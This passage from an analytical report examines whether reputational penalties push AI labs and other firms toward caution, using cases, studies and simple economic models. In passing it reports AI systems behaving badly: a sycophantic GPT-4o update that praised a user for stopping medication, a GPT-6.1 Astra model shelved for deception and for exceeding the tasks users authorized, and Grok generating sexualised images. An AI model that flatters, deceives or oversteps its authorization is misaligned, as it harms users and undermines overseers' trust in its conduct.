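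Some customers even asked for the return of the model at the center of the Raine case. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in early August, so many people complained that it restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. Their complaints show that a lab can annoy its most attached customers by withdrawing a product that may be bad for some of them. The Raines had not yet sued, so the complaints aren't evidence that users knew of the danger and accepted it.

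### Business customers

On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document setting rules for its chatbots had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertisers, and the rules had not harmed them. Its shares barely moved that day, and its revenue for July to September was 26% higher than a year earlier. Revenue had kept growing after the Cambridge Analytica scandal too, although the shares fell sharply at first. Politicians reacted much faster than customers. A US senator announced an investigation the next day, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies before the end of the month. In September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta, OpenAI, xAI and four other companies to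 explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that for 11 months it had run conversations with its contractors without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The gap covered 133 million exchanges, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's growth slowed that quarter, but Mowshowitz blames disappointing models and strong competition from OpenAI. The missing filters gave business customers little reason to leave, since the people at risk were potential victims of a biological weapon, not the companies using Claude to write software.

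### Staff

OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023 how much power a lab's staff have. After the board removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. He returned within five days. The threat worked because a lab is worth very little without its researchers, but the employees used it against the directors who had accused Altman of withholding information. Many employees also stood to lose money, because OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion.

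Resignations over safety have involved fewer people. In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they had led a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic the same month. OpenAI dissolved the team. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term safety had left.

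OpenAI lost expertise it could not quickly replace, but its business did not visibly suffer. In October 2024, investors valued it at $157 billion, nearly twice its valuation in the earlier share sale. Departures like these can also make a lab less careful, because the people most likely to resign over safety are the ones who argued for it inside the company. After they leave, fewer people will object to the next hasty launch.

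OpenAI lost at least one senior employee over its Pentagon deal. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware, resigned in March 2026 and said the company had not thought hard enough about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, but most stayed in their jobs.

### Investors

Investors had an unusually clear warning about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. From late December 2025, people on the social network X used the company's chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

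On January 6, 2026, in the middle of the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than its target. The investors had probably committed much of the money before the scandal, but none publicly withdrew. A month later, Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion, slightly more than investors had reportedly paid in January. Musk controlled both companies, so that price is weak evidence of what anyone else thought xAI was worth.

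Users did not leave Grok either. Reuters reported estimates from the research firm Apptopia that Grok's share of the US chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January. Most of the victims had never used Grok, and the users who made the images got what they wanted.

The campaign against ChatGPT did not trouble investors either. OpenAI had announced $110 billion of new investment on the day of its Pentagon deal, and the total had grown to $122 billion by the end of March.

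Ratings of Anthropic's safety practices fell while its valuation rose. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that SaferAI, which grades AI developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, moving it from "moderate" to "weak". SaferAI objected that the company had replaced measurable safety thresholds with vaguer ones. A year later, it lowered the score again, to 1.7. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development under certain conditions and raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

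Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that its valuation would almost certainly have risen whatever SaferAI did. Investors may also have welcomed the changes, because a promise to pause could cost them a lot of money. Weakening that promise can make a lab look more valuable even to someone who thinks it has become less safe.

### Governments

Governments penalized xAI for Grok's scandals, but most of the penalties were brief. On July 8, 2025, after xAI changed the chatbot's instructions, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Wired, the agency that buys software for the US government then dropped a planned agreement with xAI. But on July 14, the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in late September the purchasing agency agreed to offer Grok to federal departments for 42 cents each. At that price, the delay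 lost xAI almost no revenue, though it did lose two months' access to government users.

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok over the sexualised images, but all three had restored access by early February, after xAI promised safeguards. Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations, which could lead to much heavier penalties than losing access to three countries for a few weeks.

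That month, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the Pentagon would adopt Grok. By September, the Pentagon was giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to versions of ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). It had approved ChatGPT for unclassified work only after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The Pentagon evidently cared about the security of its own data, but it did not stop buying Grok because of how it had treated strangers. Musk's political connections may also have helped.

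### A buyer that punished restraint

In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded permission to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label normally meant for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Even contractors who trusted Claude completely now had a reason to avoid it, because they could lose their military work by using it.

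The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the government's measures "potentially crippling". In court filings in March, Anthropic's executives said that one financial company had paused talks over a $15 million contract, and that two others would not complete deals worth $80 million in total unless they could cancel at any time. The executives warned that the dispute could eventually cost Anthropic billions of dollars in sales.

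Anthropic's later revenue shows little sign of damage on that scale. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives figures for the second and third quarters, and the first-quarter figure is the half-year total minus the second quarter.

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | 144% |
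| July–September | $17.0 billion | 47% |

The Pentagon contract Anthropic lost was worth up to $200 million, or about 0.6% of its revenue in those nine months. By September, Anthropic had about 250 customers that had each spent more than $10 million in the past year. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending nine times as much in total, even counting those who had left or cut back. Many customers could still have left, because retention would also be 900% if half the original spending had disappeared and the other half had grown eighteenfold.

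The shortage of computing power probably reduced Anthropic's losses, because it could give a lost customer's capacity to another customer. In the third quarter, Anthropic was so short of capacity that it spent $5.0 billion renting computing power at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts.

Anthropic also gained consumers, as the app rankings showed, and in June Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described it as one of the few companies that could sell shares to the public in any market. But Anthropic warned in its filing for that sale that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protections (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). In August, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic. In September,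 a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and the company asked the full court to rehear the case.

The reason for Anthropic's loss may matter more to other labs than the size of the loss. The government punished the company for refusing to remove limits on its product, whereas reputational deterrence requires that companies be punished for a lack of caution. A smaller lab that earned half its revenue from federal contracts would have lost a larger share of its revenue by refusing, and its managers would have had a strong reason to give in before the public heard about the dispute. The fear of losing counterparties makes a company do what its most powerful counterparties want, which is not always to be cautious.

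### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November 2026 share sale, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened 34% above the $83 sale price, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*.

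The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, had published a statement with a coalition of critics against Anthropic's "safety" branding. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses the company of recklessly trying to build AI that improves itself. Buyers were clearly not deterred, but no one can measure the statement's effect because the shares had no earlier market price to compare with. A first-day jump also mostly reflects how low the company and its banks set the sale price.

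With publicly traded shares, Anthropic will visibly lose value within minutes of a scandal. At a valuation of $2 trillion, a 1% fall costs shareholders $20 billion. Employees who own shares lose money too, which could make them more careful, but also less willing to tell a journalist about a failure that nobody else knows of.

Misleading investors about safety also becomes riskier, because shareholders can sue if the company hid a problem and its share price later fell. The State of AI points out that Anthropic's warnings about human extinction used to help it stand out as the careful lab, with very little downside. In a prospectus, the company is legally responsible for what it tells potential investors.

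Legal liability encourages companies to warn investors about as many risks as they can. The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Investors who have read these warnings will find it harder to claim later that the company misled them. If share prices react less to failures that companies have already warned about, as Jiang and colleagues found, the warnings could also shrink the reputational penalty. Chakravorti complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else (2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*).

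Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its mission of developing AI responsibly. Under Delaware law, only shareholders who together own enough stock can sue to enforce that duty. Someone who isn't a shareholder and is harmed by Claude could sue for damages but could not use this duty to make the company more careful.

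SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* raises the concern that a listing would force Anthropic to choose between its shareholders and its mission. The company's structure reduces that pressure. The founders keep their voting majority on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the directors. Ordinary shareholders who think Anthropic is too careful, or not careful enough, can do little except sell their shares.

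Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing power, and may need to raise more money, so selling still matters to it. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic is willing to pay for safety. If he is right, the company expects investors to see caution mainly as a cost, and a listing would give it a reason to hide its caution as well as its failures.

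A scandal involving Grok would be hard to detect in SpaceX's share price, just as a scandal at Waymo would be in Alphabet's. xAI accounted for a fifth of the combined company's value when it merged with SpaceX, so a scandal that destroyed 5% of xAI's value would reduce SpaceX's value by only 1%. SpaceX's listing therefore gives xAI a weaker incentive to avoid scandals than Anthropic's listing gives Anthropic.

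### Whether a safe reputation raises the stakes

A lab known for safety has more trust to lose than one known for carelessness, but people may also be more willing to forgive its mistakes. In *The Liability of Good Reputation*, Rhee and Haunschild (2006) tested which effect was stronger among carmakers, using US recalls from 1975 to 1999. They found that carmakers with better reputations lost more market share after a recall. Their explanation is that buyers expect more of a respected company, so a defect shocks them more.

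Which effect wins depends on what the failure reveals. Suppose buyers think there is a probability p that a lab is careful. A careful lab has a visible failure in a given year with probability c, and a careless one with probability k. After a failure, buyers who reason correctly will revise their belief to

p × c ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × k)

In an invented example, careful labs might have an ordinary failure 10% of the time and careless labs 20% of the time. Careful labs might have a damning failure, such as lying about a safety test, only 1% of the time, and careless labs 20%. The same pattern holds for many other probabilities.

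| Belief that the lab is careful | After an ordinary failure | After a damning failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 31% |
| 50% | 33% | 5% |
| 20% | 11% | 1% |

The most trusted lab loses eight percentage points after an ordinary failure, less than either of the others. After a damning failure, it loses 59 points, while the least trusted lab loses 19. A good reputation therefore reduces a lab's losses from bad luck but greatly increases its losses from dishonesty. Rhee and Haunschild's result suggests that car buyers treated recalls at respected companies more like damning failures than ordinary ones.

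Anthropic's missing filters might have been a similar shock, since a careful lab is expected to protect against biological weapons. But Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, which gave customers less reason to think it was dishonest. Few of those customers were in danger, whereas carmakers' customers drive the defective cars. The recall results therefore apply better to a lab whose model harms its own customers than to one whose model endangers other people.

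A lab can also attract customers who don't mind its failures. Musk promoted Grok as less restrained than its rivals, so many of its users were unlikely to leave when it turned out to have too few restraints. Some of Anthropic's customers chose it for its caution, and the surge in Claude downloads after the Pentagon dispute probably added more of them. These customers are the most likely to leave if they decide the caution isn't real.

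The same applies to staff. The State of AI reports that an employee named Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned later that year. He told The Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead. A lab that had never promised to be careful would probably not have hired him, so it could not have lost him this way.

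## Whether exposure leads to repair or concealment

The condition for caution includes a fixed chance of being found out, but a company can change that chance. It can spend money on hiding failures rather than preventing them, for example by paying the people who know to keep quiet. A reputational penalty makes a company safer only if taking care is the cheapest way to avoid it.

### Prevent, disclose or hide

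Before anything goes wrong, a company can try to prevent failures. It can also avoid testing for them, so that there are no results to leak. Once it learns of a failure that outsiders haven't noticed, it has to disclose it or hide it. If the news comes out anyway, the company can deny the problem, apologize, repair the product, or rename it and carry on.

Suppose a company has a 20% chance each year that somebody exposes a failure. Preventing the failure would cost $8 million a year. Hiding it would cost $3 million a year and cut the chance of exposure to 5%. With these invented figures, the best choice depends on how much exposure would cost:

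| Loss if exposed | Expected yearly cost of doing nothing | Of hiding | Of preventing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | **$2 million** | $3.5 million | $8 million |
| $50 million | $10 million | **$5.5 million** | $8 million |
| $200 million | $40 million | $13 million | **$8 million** |

Raising the penalty from $10 million to $50 million makes this company more secretive but no safer. Prevention becomes the cheapest choice only when the penalty passes $100 million. If the company could hide well enough to cut the chance of exposure to 1%, the penalty would have to pass $500 million.

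After a failure has happened, prevention is no longer an option. The company will then disclose if

cost of disclosing ≤ cost of hiding + chance of exposure × cost of being caught hiding

Dyck and colleagues estimated that about one in three corporate frauds is exposed. At those odds, if hiding a failure takes almost no money or effort, a company does better by admitting it only when the penalty for being caught is more than three times the penalty for admitting it. If customers become twice as angry about all failures, both penalties double and the company's choice stays the same. Their anger favors admission only if it is much greater for cover-ups. Telang and Wattal found no sign that investors reacted less harshly when software vendors announced their own flaws. Officials can be less forgiving of concealment. California suspended Cruise's permits partly because of the company's account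 of the San Francisco crash.

Disclosing early can also hurt a company, because it often doesn't yet know what happened. Knight and Nurse describe how TalkTalk's chief executive went on national radio in October 2015, just after the company had discovered its breach, and admitted she didn't know whether the stolen data was encrypted. She drew heavy criticism for it. A lawyer might reasonably advise another company to wait a week before disclosing, and that delay can easily stretch to a year.

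### Facial analysis companies that an audit named

One of the best-documented repairs in AI followed an audit called Gender Shades. In May 2017, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the results to the companies in December 2017, and The New York Times published them, naming the companies, in February 2018.

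*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the first audit's test in August 2018 and added two companies. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | In the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
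| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

IBM released a new version 66 days after the researchers privately warned it, and the other two audited companies took about 190 days. Microsoft and IBM both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates, so it almost certainly had some influence. But nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast as the audited companies, from a worse start.

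The companies had good reasons to choose repair. They could not hide the problem, because anyone could buy access to the software and run the test again. The repair also reduced overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so it is hard to separate the fear of reputational damage from the ordinary wish to sell more accurate software. A lab would face a harder choice if a safety fix made its model slower or less useful.

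The companies also concentrated on what the audit had measured. In 2019, the US standards agency NIST examined 189 algorithms from across the industry, including ones that check whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but the follow-up audit found 17%, because IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. To reduce bias, IBM also collected a more diverse set of faces from the photo site Flickr, but it did so without asking the people in the pictures.

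### Mine owners who had to tell investors

American mines provide stronger evidence that visibility changes conduct. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include their safety citations and injuries. They must also file an 8-K form whenever an inspector issues an "imminent danger order" for a serious hazard. The mine-safety regulator was already publishing these records on its website, so the law mostly brought them to a new audience.

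Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* describes a 2017 study in which Hans Christensen and three colleagues compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners don't. After Dodd-Frank's mine-safety disclosure rule took effect, safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% at the mines with SEC-registered owners, relative to the others. According to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, the sample covered 151 SEC-registered owners and the study measured citations per hour of inspection, so fewer inspections can't explain the fall in citations.

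Mine operators report their own injuries, so a worried company could have left some out. But government inspectors issue the citations, and those fell almost as much as reported injuries did. Productivity also dropped by 0.9% relative to the other mines. Underreporting injuries wouldn't slow production, so the drop suggests that miners were taking more care.

Investors reacted to the filings. The median share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse when a citation appeared in an 8-K as well as on the regulator's website. Mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much after an imminent danger order if the company had reported it in an 8-K. This fits reputational deterrence well, although managers may also have feared legal trouble over anything they filed with the SEC.

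An inspector's order triggers the mining report automatically. Mining companies therefore have much less opportunity to hide incidents than AI developers would have under the proposed 8-K item for AI incidents, which would let developers decide what to report.

### What boards change after a cyberattack

Kamiya and colleagues compared companies that had lost customers' financial information to hackers with similar companies that had not been attacked, looking at board behavior as well as sales and credit ratings. After an attack, the victims' boards became 19 percentage points more likely to monitor company-wide risks explicitly, mostly by giving the job to a committee.

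Boards also changed how they paid chief executives. The share of pay from bonuses fell by 5 percentage points and the share from stock options fell by 6.6 points, while the share from restricted stock rose by 10.4 points. Options encourage risk-taking because they pay off if the share price rises, but their holder loses no more from a large fall than from a small one. Restricted stock, which the executive cannot sell right away, keeps losing value as the price falls, so the change gives chief executives more reason to avoid disasters.

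The punishment was mild, however. Total pay did not change significantly, and an earlier version of the study by Kamiya and colleagues found that chief executives of attacked companies were no more likely to leave. Daniele Bianchi and Onur Kemal Tosun's study of 41 breached companies even suggests that pay held up better at breached companies than at others. According to Private Banker International, average pay fell by more than $2 million a year at companies that hackers had not targeted, and Bianchi thought breached companies were investing more in their management. With only 41 breached companies, a few large pay packages could strongly affect the result.

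These findings do not show that the companies became harder to hack. A new risk committee can do useful work or just produce paperwork, and the study did not measure how often hackers got in again. The findings also do not show that the companies made changes because of their reputations. In the model that Kamiya and colleagues use, a company with enough money that already understood its risks should not change its policies after an attack. They conclude that boards changed course because they had underestimated the danger, which a board could learn from an attack even if the public never heard about it.

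### Cyberattacks that companies kept quiet

Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne studied cyberattacks from 2010 to 2015. They compared attacks that companies announced themselves with attacks that companies knew about but kept quiet until an outsider revealed them. They summarize the results in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018).

| Average fall in share price | Company disclosed | Company hid the attack |
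|---|---|---|
| Over three days | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Over a month | 0.72% | 3.56% |

Amir and colleagues conclude that managers disclose mild cyberattacks and hide serious ones. Investors might have reacted more strongly to hidden attacks because of the cover-up, even if those attacks were no more serious. The researchers therefore also compared the attacks using the companies' own damage estimates and an index based on the type and amount of data stolen. The hidden attacks were more severe on both measures.

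Even if the whole difference were a penalty for hiding, it might not be enough to deter concealment. Being caught would then do a company about five times as much damage as owning up, so it would still do better to keep quiet whenever the chance of exposure was below one in five.

The same figures give an estimate of how suspicious investors have to be before managers come forward. Suppose managers disclose every attack that would cost less than some cutoff and hide the rest. If the disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the cutoff, their average of 0.72% implies a cutoff of 1.44%. A manager whose attack is exactly at the cutoff gains nothing by choosing one way or the other, so keeping quiet must also cost 1.44%. It costs something because investors mark down a silent company that might be hiding an attack:

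investors' suspicion × 3.56% = 1.44%

That puts investors' suspicion at about 40%. Investors are rarely that suspicious of a company when there is no news about it. Listed companies disclosed only about 300 attacks over the whole period, many of them after someone else had found out.

Companies that hid attacks tended to have fewer analysts following them and weaker corporate governance. They were also less likely to be technology companies, which shareholders sue more often. Almost every announced attack leads to a lawsuit, which is probably why managers keep quiet, but a high risk of being sued for hiding an attack gives them more reason to disclose it. The result for technology companies is weaker than the others because a company's industry is a crude measure of that risk.

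Managers can sometimes escape the penalty themselves by selling their shares before the news comes out. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant trading by managers while companies were withholding news of attacks. Managers traded less where state law clearly required the company to report the attack.

These results also cast doubt on the small average losses in the data-breach studies, most of which relied on attacks that companies had chosen to announce. If the worst attacks stay hidden, a typical breach may do more damage than the averages suggest, but the company may also be less likely to face consequences for it.

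### Uber's $100,000 secret

In 2016, hackers told Uber's chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, that they had downloaded a company database. It held information about 57 million passengers and drivers, including about 600,000 driver's license numbers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach. According to ASIS International's *Former Uber CSO Joe Sullivan Convicted of Hiding Cyberattack*, Sullivan paid the hackers $100,000 in Bitcoin instead of telling the agency, and disguised the payment as a "bug bounty", a reward that companies pay to friendly hackers who report flaws. The hackers also signed nondisclosure agreements.

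The secret lasted about a year. Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in August 2017, announced the breach that November and fired Sullivan. A new chief executive has much less to lose from an old failure and may even benefit from exposing it, so a change of leadership can end a cover-up.

In 2018, Uber paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia, 1,480 times what it had paid the hackers. The settlement covered both the breach and Uber's failure to report it, so we can't tell how much of the money was a penalty for concealment. Federal prosecutors later agreed not to charge the company, partly because its new managers had disclosed the breach.

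A jury convicted Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing justice and concealing a felony in October 2022. The chief prosecutor then said her office would not tolerate concealment by executives "more interested in protecting their reputation" (Fortune, 2022). In this case, fear of a reputational penalty had contributed to the crime. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine (Nicodemus, 2023). An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025, finding that calling the hack a bug bounty had not made it legal (Courthouse News, *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up*, 2025). Sullivan sought a rehearing, which the Justice Department opposed that September.

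Sullivan's sentence was light, but the risk of a personal conviction can deter the people who would carry out a cover-up. A security chief gains little from saving shareholders $100 million and has a lot to lose by becoming a felon. That deterrent comes from criminal law, though. Sullivan was convicted of obstructing a federal investigation and of concealing the hackers' crime. A lab that keeps quiet about a failed safety test usually isn't doing either.

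### How companies respond to AI incidents

Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to pick out the responses described in their 9,705 news articles about AI incidents. The model found about 6,900 articles that described at least one response. The table shows how often each of the main types appeared, as a range because the articles come from three databases.

| Response | Share of articles with a response |
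|---|---|
| Action by a court, the police or a regulator | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 20–25% |
| Compensation or limits on sales | 13–16% |
| Denial or refusal to act | 3–4% |

Popchanovska and colleagues counted only responses reported in articles, and found far more repair than denial. They think the true share of avoidance and denial is higher, because articles rarely report that a company said nothing. They also counted announced plans as responses without checking whether the company carried them out.

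Companies may have kept quiet in some of the remaining 29% of articles, but others did not describe an AI incident, so this share doesn't measure silence either. The share with no response was only 5% in the AI Incident Database, where people submit the reports, and 35% in the OECD's automated collection. The data also include only one article per incident, usually the first, so a repair like IBM's, which took 66 days, would often come too late to count.

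More of these articles mention outside authorities than mention companies restricting their systems. News coverage probably exaggerates the difference, since lawsuits are public and engineers' fixes usually aren't. Still, it is a reason not to credit reputation for every repair. In 2023, OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy and fixed several privacy problems after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop using Italians' data. Throughout, the company said it believed it was obeying the law.

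After Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline admitted that the answer was misleading and said it would update the chatbot. But it refused to pay the refund, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$812. The news site CNET had to correct more than half of its AI-written articles. It paused the project and told staff it would stop generating articles with AI, but a month later it was reportedly preparing to start again.

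### Three reversals at AI labs

AI labs have also changed course after criticism or bad test results, sometimes before the public knew anything was wrong. It is hard to tell whether they did so to protect their reputations, because they could also have been meeting a legal duty, trying to sell a better product, or acting on a sincere belief that the change was right.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It praised bad business ideas and congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. Users mocked the update online, and within three days OpenAI began to withdraw it. OpenAI later explained that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because automated tests looked good and users in a trial liked the new version.

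OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update quickly and without a regulator asking it to, which suggests that public ridicule mattered. But users could also see the flattery, so OpenAI may just have been responding to its customers. It brought GPT-4o back in August after customers complained about losing it, which fits that explanation better than a new concern for safety. Fear of embarrassment did not prevent the update's release, since OpenAI went ahead despite a warning from testers.

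Exposure may have made OpenAI more careful. The company promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when other measurements looked good.

Seventeen months later, OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, attributed this explanation to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorized.

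OpenAI acted before GPT-6.1 Astra could hurt anyone, which is consistent with successful deterrence but also with good product management. A business that lets a model work on its own systems doesn't want one that exceeds its instructions, so releasing the model could have driven customers away even without a scandal. The law is a weaker explanation. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish, but those plans only have to cover catastrophic risks, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation.

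Shelving the release was probably not very expensive, since the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, about a month after the model's own planned date. A lab that gave up a year's lead because of a danger no customer would notice would be showing much more than concern for its image. Shelving a release also addresses only the risk the public can see. OpenAI could have kept using the model internally, where a failure would be far less likely to become news.

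On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill under consideration. The draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would have overridden some state laws. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

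Reputation is a more convincing cause here than in the two OpenAI cases. No law required the change, and the bill had nothing to do with how well Claude works. Anthropic had also been circulating the draft until the leak, and a company known for safety has a lot to lose by appearing to weaken safety rules. But Anthropic may have changed the wording to keep safety advocates from turning members of Congress against the bill. The original wording may also have been a drafting mistake.

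The promise covered only the part about state laws, and Anthropic could keep it by changing a few sentences or by making a real concession. The leak also gave the company a reason to show its next draft to fewer people.

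## Rivalry, shared blame and harms larger than the company

A company that cannot hide its failures may still profit from carelessness if its losses from exposure are smaller than the harm it causes. A rival may take the market while the company tests its product. If the product fails, competitors may suffer part of the loss of trust. And if the damage exceeds everything the company owns, neither angry customers nor courts can make it pay in full.

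### Racing to build the most powerful AI

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety work, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays the finish.

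If more companies share the same total resources, each spends a larger fraction on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Once there are enough companies, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off.

An invented example shows how that can be rational. Suppose the first company to build AGI earns $100 billion if it is safe, but there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that costs every company $300 billion, whoever caused it. On average, the winner gains $70 billion and loses $90 billion, so all the companies would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a company that drops out gives up its chance at the $70 billion expected gain, and still faces the $90 billion expected loss if a rival builds AGI.

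Reputation is little help in this situation. The catastrophe hurts careful and careless companies alike, so avoiding blame for it is worth very little.

The number of companies also determines whether extra resources make them safer. Below the critical number, companies expect to gain from AGI, and giving each more resources lowers the risk of catastrophe. Above it, more resources raise the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with few companies.

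The researchers also found that a company can benefit from a believable promise to go slower, because its rivals should then slow down too, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of them work. Reputation could make such a promise believable if the company would lose enough trust by breaking it. But Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month that it dropped its promise to pause. Rivals have little reason to slow down in response to a promise that a company can drop with so little harm to itself.

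Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about one company's restraint. The paper models three labs that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each gains from arriving first but counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. If only one lab slowed to that pace, its rivals would slow down too, but not as much.

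The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition so that racing labs would choose that pace. The 4.1% also depends on safety research making later models much less dangerous. The model is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting the risk. For example, if every lab had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25% but could otherwise race freely, the risk would fall only to 53.6%. Reputational pressure that led labs to test more but not to slow down might have a similarly limited effect.

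### When competition leads to early launches

Competition sometimes makes companies less careful, and *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, examines when it does. In its model, two companies each have a new AI product that may be unsafe, and each can launch it now or test it first and launch later. An unsafe product causes a catastrophe as soon as it is launched, and the company pays for part of the damage. The company can then withdraw the product to prevent further harm.

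Suppose two companies are developing the same kind of product. A safe product earns $10 billion in each of two periods if one company has the whole market, and an unsafe one costs its maker $10 billion. If the product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, launching without testing loses $1 billion on average. If tests always detect danger, the two companies together earn the most by testing first.

But a company that launches early and turns out to have a safe product keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives. The value of this advantage is

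chance that both products are safe × (first company's market share − 50%) × $10 billion

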